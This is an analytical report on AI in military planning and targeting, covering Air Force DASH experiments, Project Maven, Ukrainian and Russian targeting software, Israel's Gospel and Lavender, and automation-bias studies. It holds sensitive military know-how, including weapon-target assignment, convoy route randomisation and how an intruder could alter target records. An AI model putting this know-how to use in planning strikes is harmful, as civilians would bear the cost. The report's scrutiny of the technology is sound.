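- Commanders who see how quickly software works may cut the time and staff for the judgements that it cannot speed up. If the software then fails, there may be too few people to plan by hand.
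- Officers may stop double-checking information because they assume that the software has already cross-checked it.
- The data may be incomplete, false or unlike the training data. A program that learned to find tanks in pictures of European winters may miss them in a desert.
- The AI may fail without warning. An image classifier, for example, can report high confidence in a wrong label.

One proposal for limiting AI failures is to give language models only narrow jobs, such as preparing a version of an order that an ally is allowed to read. The proposal also includes better displays, and training and certification for operators.

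Whether staffs get more time to check plans depends on how commanders use the time that software saves. If software cuts allocation from 15 hours to 15 minutes, a staff could spend five hours looking for mistakes and still finish nearly ten hours sooner. If the commander asks for a new plan every hour instead, the staff will have less time to check each one than it has now.

### The DASH experiments

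The Air Force has tested some of this work in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Over about two weeks, software teams build tools for a small part of battle management, and military staff try them in simulated battles. *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025), from the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes the first event, held in April 2025 with American and Canadian personnel.

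In an Air Force experiment, battle staff ran one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With the AI tools, they made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Air Force figures in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force said the software's error rate was about the same as people's. Because the AI run came second, practice may explain some of the improvement.

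In July 2025, DASH 2 tested software that ranked the weapons available against a given target. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. That is about 300 options per problem. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of 300 options would be invalid. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to read all 300, so in practice the officer depends on the software's ranking.

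The Air Force put the gain in speed at sixteen-fold, but figures that Major General Robert Claude gave reporters imply a much larger one. People took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is 120 times as fast for a set of plans, or 400 times as fast per plan. But Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Some proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor, but the plan may look normal to an officer who does not check the forecast.

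In DASH 3, in September 2025, AI systems and people produced complete courses of action for problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that the AI systems took less than a minute and people about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans.

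Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, described several limits of this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the participants under pressure and given them unfamiliar problems. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the 97 per cent figure had also reworked the spreadsheets and written guidance so its program could use them. None of the tools was ready for operations, and generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

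Henley notes that the simulation also did not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that the developers had solved the problem with infrared weapons and cloud.

The 48 per cent figure is also relevant to human approval, because staff who struggle to make a valid plan in an unfamiliar situation may also struggle to recognise a bad one from a machine. A sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he would normally think of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He welcomed software that suggested such options, but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The published results compare the quality of human and machine plans, but do not report how often people caught the machine's bad ones. Major General Luke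 Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle management programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he preferred to start with narrow uses of AI, because officers would still have a good idea of what the results should look like.

Colonel Ryan Bell, whose Army brigade had spent a year building language models into its planning, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the models were not good at developing courses of action because they did not really understand three-dimensional space.

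In May 2026, the Air Force joined three tools from different companies: one identified objects or events, another matched capabilities to them and the third generated plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that a captain's team completed five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, though the Air Force was still analysing the data. Joining tools can also compound errors. If three tools are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 per cent of the time.

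Another DASH followed in July 2026. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario and set ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These conditions are more realistic, but they make it harder to say what share of the plans is right. The article gives no figures for speed or quality.

### How far the parcel comparison holds

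Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare military planning to parcel delivery. Companies such as UPS, FedEx and Amazon assign huge numbers of packages to vehicles every day and adjust the schedule when something changes. Bombs and shells also have to get from a depot to a destination on time, so much of the mathematics is the same. They concede that UPS does not deliver in contested areas or off-road, and point to Army research on planning routes there.

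An enemy disrupts supplies differently from a storm, because the enemy tries to close the road that matters most. Suppose a supply plan uses ten bridges and cannot work without one of them. An accident that closes a bridge at random has a one in ten chance of closing the critical one, but an enemy who knows the plan will choose that bridge.

The fastest route can also be too predictable. Suppose a convoy can take road A in two hours or road B in three, and the enemy has one ambush team that stops any convoy on the road it watches. A program that minimises driving time always chooses A. Once the enemy notices, it can stop every convoy. If the convoys instead choose A at random with probability p, the enemy's best choice of road stops a share of them equal to

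max(p, 1 − p)

This is lowest when p is one half. Half the convoys then get through, and the average journey takes two and a half hours instead of two. A parcel company has no reason to accept the longer journey, but a military planner might, though only if the software assumes that the enemy learns.

False data is a similar problem. Parcel companies deal with wrong addresses and broken scanners, but those errors are not usually planned to do the most damage. An enemy that gets into a supply network could make a full depot look empty, so that trucks drive past it, or mark a mined road as clear. Checking one source against another helps only if the enemy has not corrupted both.

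The comparison works best far from the fighting, where most roads, ports and airfields stay open. Transportation Command, which received DART in 1991, does much of its work there. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that, during the 2026 war on Iran, the command seated data specialists beside its operations staff for the first time. The specialists built about 33 apps in two weeks, aiming for a first working version of each within 24 hours.

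One tool summarised the previous day's movements and late arrivals in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. Another searched State Department cables for news that could affect transport, such as limits on flying over a country. The command's chief data and AI officer gave Vincent these figures but no error rates. If the software misses a cable about closed airspace, a loaded aircraft may have to turn back. The command could estimate how often the tool misses important cables by having someone read a sample in full and count them.

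## Shared targeting platforms, 2017 to 2026

Software that proposes targets has to recognise objects such as enemy tanks, which software that plans transport does not. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to develop software that could do this in drone video. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using the targeting platform that developed from it, and Ukraine, Russia and Israel had built their own systems.

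### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began because American drones and satellites were recording far more than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, approved the project in April 2017, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it until late 2021. His team used computer vision, in which software learns from labelled pictures to find objects in new ones.

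The first users of Project Maven's software, special operations troops in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it, according to a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. One reason, Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, was that the software analyzed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered on and off as it detected and lost the same object. It also marked far too much.

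The Maven team then sent someone who knew how drone analysts work, and the operators began to adjust the software. One choice was whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a later raid, the software found someone analysts had missed, hiding in bushes.

Besides marks on a video, Cukor wanted a digital map where an officer could click a white dot to get the coordinates for an attack, Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. He hoped Google would build the map, but Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data analysis company, built what became the Maven Smart System.

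The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for artillery targeting in 2020, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find Russian equipment and sent the locations to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest", a name that avoided the word "target". The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how Maven's software improved. Developers worked beside the soldiers in 90-day cycles, revising the software and trying it again in the next exercise. When soldiers noticed that the weather was making an algorithm less accurate, they could ask for a better version, and some operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. DARPA's 1983 plan had called for software that troops could change themselves, but Maven's users still needed the developers'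 help.

### From a detection to a fire order

Suppose a satellite photographs a tank under a line of trees. With the Maven Smart System, the tank passes through six steps:

1. **Detection.** A computer vision model draws a yellow box around the object and labels it. An analyst accepts or corrects the label.
2. **Nomination.** The staff add the tank to the list of proposed targets, check that an attack would be lawful, and rank it against the others.
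3. **Pairing with a weapon.** The software lists the aircraft and batteries nearby and ranks them, using the time each would need to strike, its distance and its fuel.
4. **Approval.** The request goes up the chain of command to someone with the authority to order the attack.
5. **Transfer.** Maven sends the approved mission to the artillery's own software, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which passes it to the guns.
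6. **Assessment.** Analysts examine new images and store their judgement of the damage in the same system.

In a conference speech in August 2024, General John Cogbill, who had joined the corps that June, described the fifth step as digitally passing targets "to a shooter", the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. CSIS quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that before Maven the staff needed eight or nine systems for this work and moved detections between them by hand.

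Maven's developers counted six points in the targeting cycle where people used to make decisions. Manson, drawing on her reporting in 2023 and 2024, told Hendrix that computers were replacing people at three of these points and that at another the person was becoming a supervisor. A person still made the final decision to attack, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but that person relied on more automated steps than before. Kraus quotes an officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The remark does not show how many of the accepted detections were wrong, or whether the officer would have noticed.

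In October 2019, while American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the men inside as three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but computer vision could not establish whether the people inside were fighters.

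### The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000

The best-known figure for Maven's effect comes from Probasco. She wrote that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS later called this comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity.

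Probasco, a researcher at CSET, studied how the Army developed the software. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She does not say who made the comparison with 2003 and gives no times, target counts or error rates for either cell.

The two cells in Probasco's comparison differed in much more than their software. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps was practising against targets its own side had set up. Satellites, communications and ordinary computers had also improved over the 20 years in between. A controlled comparison would give similar teams the same targets, with one team using Maven and the other the older tools, and would measure both speed and mistakes.

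The staff numbers may not cover the same work either. If the 2,000 included people who planned routine flights or ran the headquarters, many of them had jobs that the 20 did not do. The 20 also relied on people outside the cell. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and some of their engineers joined the exercises. Manson told The Wire China that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies Maven's image recognition, has a contract worth $700 million for labelling images alone. If, for example, 300 outside workers supported ten cells, each cell's share would be 30, which would bring its total to 50 people, compared with 2,000.

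The saving could still be large, since moving data between eight or nine systems by hand takes many people. Other figures suggest a gain in speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the NGA's director, told a conference in 2025 that one targeting cell had cut its timeline from hours to minutes in an exercise, Breaking Defense reported. He also said the delay between an object appearing and the software detecting it as a potential target had fallen by 80 per cent (Defense One, 2025). Both figures come from the head of the agency that ran the programme, and neither measures how often the detections were right.

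Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Detection accuracy

The most widely quoted accuracy figures come from Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024). Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60 per cent, and at times under 30 per cent in snow or other bad conditions. The developers have since retrained the models many times.

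Earlier reports disagree widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a figure of about 80 per cent from a week after the first combat trials began. By contrast, Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. The two numbers may measure different things, because "accuracy" can refer to either of these:

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

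recall = objects found ÷ all objects present

Suppose there are 100 tanks in an area, and the software marks 150 objects, of which 60 are tanks. Its recall, the share of the tanks it finds, is 60 per cent, but its precision, the share of its marks that are tanks, is only 40 per cent. Reports that it finds most of the tanks and that most of its detections are wrong would both be true. Users can trade one measure for the other by changing how confident the software must be before it marks an object. If a stricter setting leaves 60 marks, of which 45 are tanks, precision rises to 75 per cent and recall falls to 45 per cent.

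An army might want software that is worse than its soldiers at identifying targets because the software can search more images. If analysts with a success rate of 84 per cent have time to examine only a tenth of the images, they will find about 8 of the 100 tanks. Software that searches all the images finds 60, along with 90 false detections that the analysts have to remove. The gain depends on the analysts checking the marks, because if they accept all 150, the artillery will receive 90 false targets.

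Accuracy fell most when the software was used in new surroundings. Manson told The Wire China that models that had become good enough in the desert scored 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green. In Ukraine, the models at first could not recognise tanks or tell whether a tank still had its turret, so they were of no use for damage assessment. Scores of 10 to 30 per cent rose again only after companies had retrained the models on new satellite images. Such software may therefore be least accurate in the first days of a war.

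Newer accuracy figures are scarce. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the NGA has created formal evaluation criteria for image models and accredited two, including one in Maven, but accreditation does not provide a public accuracy score. Manson said in 2026 that the models for recognising Chinese ships were still less accurate than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data. A drop of spray on a small boat's camera could interrupt tracking. She also reported that Maven's developers had struggled to say whether algorithms were better than people, partly because they had no baseline for human accuracy. The 84 per cent figure covers only one kind of object and one group of soldiers.

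### The spread to 100,000 users

The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives later figures from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, of about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war on Iran had increased demand. Palantir claimed that the number was doubling every six months. At that rate, 20,000 users would have grown to about 50,000 by January and about 127,000 by September, which roughly matches the Pentagon's figures. The counts do not measure how many people use the system every day or how many of them work on targets.

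Every American combatant command now uses Maven, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. In March 2026, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget. The platform has also taken on more jobs, a change reflected in the headline of Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Companies have added language models and software agents to Maven's image recognition.

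Such growth makes the system more useful, since everyone can work from the same information, but it also makes an error or outage more damaging. Mazol said secure computing power was one of the Pentagon's biggest problems, because the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, told Manson he worried that Palantir may become too central to replace. A headquarters that has retired its older systems cannot easily return to them if the new one fails or its price rises.

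### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Advocates of Maven argue that better information will protect civilians. In November 2026, Shabibi tested this claim in an analysis for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Maven arrived at an American base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared allegations of American strikes there, collected by Airwars, from the two years before and the two years after Maven's arrival. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures. The last row is calculated from the first two.

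| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

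The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is weak. The share of strikes that caused harm rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but chance alone would produce a gap this wide roughly a quarter of the time even if the true rate had stayed the same. The number of deaths per strike is even less certain, because a single strike can kill many people.

The analysis cannot show that Maven caused the rise in strikes either. In 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for part of Somalia, where strikes had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve attacks, and the military made more use of contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths. Operators in Somalia disconnected Maven at first, so some strikes in the later period probably did not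 involve it, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that US forces had confirmed or for which Airwars judged the evidence fair. The minimums in Shabibi's two periods add up to 104, more than Airwars' minimum of 91, so the analysis either included weaker allegations or used revised records. Official figures would not have been a better basis, because by early 2020 the US command for Africa had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars had counted at least 71, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020).

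Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia data support that conclusion. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures in the reply as reported by Bot Mutiny. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to release records of which strikes used Maven, so that researchers could compare them with similar strikes that did not.

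### Delta, Kropyva and GIS Arta

Volunteers and soldiers began writing Ukraine's targeting software after Russia's first invasion in 2014, and units often chose their own programs. Three programs with different functions became especially well known.

Delta is the system most similar to Maven. It maintains the common operational picture, and units use it to share drone video and plan operations. Early in the full-scale war, Ukrainian officials said it was producing about 1,500 confirmed Russian targets a day. That figure counts targets in the system, many of which drones or observers would have found without Delta.

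An exercise in Estonia in 2025 gives a better idea of Delta's effect. A team of about ten Ukrainians played the enemy, using drones and Delta. In about half a day of simulated fighting, they destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026. But the Ukrainians had years of combat experience that their opponents lacked, so the result does not show how much of their success was due to Delta.

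Smaller units, especially artillery, use Kropyva on tablets. A soldier marks a target on the map, and the program calculates the direction and elevation for the gun. According to Ukrainian accounts, it cut the time to return fire on enemy artillery by 90 per cent. The comparison is usually with paper maps and hand calculation, but drones arrived in the same years, so the program probably accounts for only part of the reduction.

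GIS Arta assigns each target to a suitable weapon nearby, and journalists have compared it to Uber, which matches passengers with nearby drivers. Suppose a drone pilot reports a Russian truck. One howitzer is close but has no shells, another is ready but out of range, and a mortar is free and can reach the truck. The software assigns the truck to the mortar. This is a small weapon-target assignment problem, and a simple rule solves it well as long as targets arrive one at a time. The Times reported in May 2022 that GIS Arta had cut the time from finding a target to firing from 20 minutes to one. Nobody has published the measurements behind this figure, and one minute is more likely to be a good case than an average. The system also lets commanders spread out their guns, which makes them harder to destroy.

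The three programs depend on communications to different degrees. Kropyva stores its maps on the tablet and can calculate a shot without a network, although it needs a radio or data link to receive targets from others. Delta and GIS Arta lose much of their value without a connection, which at the front often means Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. When Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, the head of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the entire front. Ukraine's government allowed Delta's cloud servers to operate abroad, where Russian missiles are less likely to reach them, but this doesn't help a unit that has lost its connection.

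Hackers also target shared software. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers were sending Delta users false security updates that contained malware. The damage from such attacks is hard to measure. In 2016, for example, the security company CrowdStrike reported that Russian hackers had hidden spyware in a copy of an artillery app by Yaroslav Sherstuk, a Ukrainian officer who later helped to create GIS Arta. CrowdStrike linked the spyware to the loss of more than 80 per cent of Ukraine's D-30 howitzers. It reduced the figure to 15 to 20 per cent after the International Institute for Strategic Studies, whose data it had used, said that it had misread them. Ukraine's army denied that the app had caused any losses.

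### Russia's Svod

Russian units started the full-scale war with command software that many found too slow, and they supplemented it with programs written by volunteers and commercial services. Some used the chat service Discord to share live drone video. When Russia's internet regulator blocked Discord in October 2024, Russian military bloggers complained that the block had disrupted the army's work.

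Russia's defence ministry began introducing its own system, Svod, in 2025. The ministry says Svod combines satellite, aerial and electronic intelligence with open sources, models the situation and suggests decisions to commanders, who see the results on tablets. Svod's role is more ambitious than GIS Arta's because it covers courses of action as well as artillery fire. The ministry says Svod will speed up decisions, but there is no independent measurement of its effect.

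Svod needs timely reports to stay current, and Russian units have had trouble with their communications links. Many relied on smuggled Starlink terminals until February 2026, when SpaceX and Ukraine began blocking terminals in Ukraine that were not registered with the Ukrainian authorities. An army that builds its own software still depends on an outside company if it sends its data over that company's satellites.

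### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military used two AI systems to generate targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel had produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. These figures, like those for Maven, measure output. An army description of the system gave its goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification of the target. Such a match would be a good sign if careful analysts reached the same conclusions independently, but it would also occur if analysts approved every recommendation.

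Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six intelligence officers spoke to Abraham anonymously. By their account, the software learned the characteristics of known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90 per cent had been identified correctly. The army then allowed officers to treat Lavender's list much like an order. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

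That check would catch very few errors. Suppose 10 people in a list of 100 have no real connection to the militants, and one of the 10 is a woman. Confirming that each target is a man would catch only one of the 10 mistakes, even if the reviewer spent an hour on it. A useful review would have to examine the evidence that linked each person to the group.

The army denied the central claims, telling The Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict less over the software than over what the officers did, because a database that produces ratings is formally still a tool even if officers follow the ratings without checking them. The 20-second and 10 per cent figures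 come from anonymous testimony, and the army has not published records that would confirm or refute them.

Later reporting supports part of Abraham's account. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a New York Times investigation from December 2024, found that the army had used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and turned to AI to find new ones on a vast scale. It also reported that officers often used a crude statistical model to estimate how many civilians were in a building. The Washington Post's *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (2024) described a dispute among senior officers over the quality of AI-generated intelligence, and reported that an internal audit found some of the language software had misunderstood Arabic slang.

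Commanders made two choices that better software would not have changed. The first was where to set the cut-off score. On a hypothetical list, 10,000 people score above 90, with 5 per cent of them misidentified, and another 20,000 score between 70 and 90, with 20 per cent misidentified. A cut-off of 90 gives 500 mistaken names, and lowering it to 70 gives 4,500 with the same program. Abraham's sources said that the number of people on the real list also depended on how broadly the army defined a militant.

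The second choice was how many civilians an attack could kill. Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times found that an order on 7 October 2023 allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful.

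These limits matter more than the reported error rate. If the army attacks 100 junior militants and the software has identified every one correctly, a limit of 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each still allows up to 1,500 to 2,000 in total, though many strikes would kill fewer. An error rate of 10 per cent adds ten wrongly chosen men and the people around them. Better software would have spared those ten, but the army would have had to change its orders to reduce the number of bystanders officers were allowed to put at risk.

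### The warning about the Army's new command system

Maven lets administrators limit what each user sees according to role and security clearance. The US Army's prototype for a shared platform, Next Generation Command and Control, initially lacked that protection. A team led by Anduril that included Palantir and Microsoft was building it for the 4th Infantry Division. In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, warned in an internal memo that the prototype posed a "very high risk". Reuters published the memo's main findings in October.

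According to the memo, the Army could not control who saw what, monitor what users did or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance. Users could therefore misuse classified information without leaving a record. One outside application had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

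In a targeting system, such faults can let an intruder change records as well as read them. The intruder could move a target's coordinates or delete a hospital from the no-strike list. The officer who approves the attack would see an ordinary proposal, and investigators would have no log showing who had altered the record.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing weaknesses. The Army said it had already mitigated the problems. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of the programme, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Early prototypes normally have flaws, and the Army found these before the division took the system to war. But the Army has not published a second assessment, so outsiders have only its statement that the repairs worked.

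## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Records from a real headquarters seldom show how often officers catch wrong labels, because nobody knows at the time which labels are wrong. In experiments, researchers plant the errors themselves, so they can count how many people follow bad advice. They can also change one condition at a time. But the experiments are less realistic, since most participants have been students, doctors or members of the public.

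### Steady accuracy and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an early experiment in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions and missed some. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed the same throughout, either high or low. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed. A routine whose reliability keeps changing probably gives people a reason to keep checking.

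The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. However, freeing reviewers from other work may not always prevent automation bias. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a research review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found it in single tasks too, typically diagnoses, where checking an answer is hard. The review also supports the finding about steadiness. As quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it reports that people made significantly more errors of reliance when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

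A study of mammograms shows how large the errors can be. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

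| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of these cases wrong. The study compared correct advice with incorrect advice rather than a trusted system with an untested one, so it does not isolate the effect of the first ten suggestions.

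People can also make mistakes when the machine gives no warning. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged, and they acted on alerts that were clinically incorrect. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced errors. The researchers expected interruptions and harder tasks to change the amount of bias, but neither did.

### Ten aircraft in nine countries

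In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the question using a military task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then completed ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some features partly or wholly hidden.

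After the first answer, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and the participant could keep the answer or switch. The researchers varied three things at random:

- The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- It had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing and training.
- Its advice was either right or wrong.

These combinations make eight conditions. In a ninth, no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

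People switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it disagreed with about half of all first answers, however skilled the participants were. If people rarely switched when the advice agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI. The index combined a short quiz (knowledge), exposure to the subject (familiarity), and programming or use of AI applications (experience). The table gives the predicted chance that a person would switch after advice from an AI:

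| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

They interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this reading, complete novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and those with the most knowledge come closest to relying on it the right amount.

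The curve shows only how often people switched answers. Since half of the advice was right, a person who switched more may have been correcting more mistakes. Another result fits the theory better. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad.

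The right-hand end of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The researchers also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people who already knew a lot may have differed from the others in other ways.

The adviser's description also affected how often people switched. They switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training they preferred the algorithm. They seem to have expected a partly trained algorithm to be better than a partly trained analyst. People who were confident in their own skill switched less. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent after AI advice for those who got none right.

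### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The researchers measured automation bias using only the easy rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. They counted a trial as automation bias if the participant switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, and as algorithm aversion if the participant did not follow correct advice.

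| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice, where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

The trial counts explain why there are two rates for the same behaviour. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so the expected number of trials is

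236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

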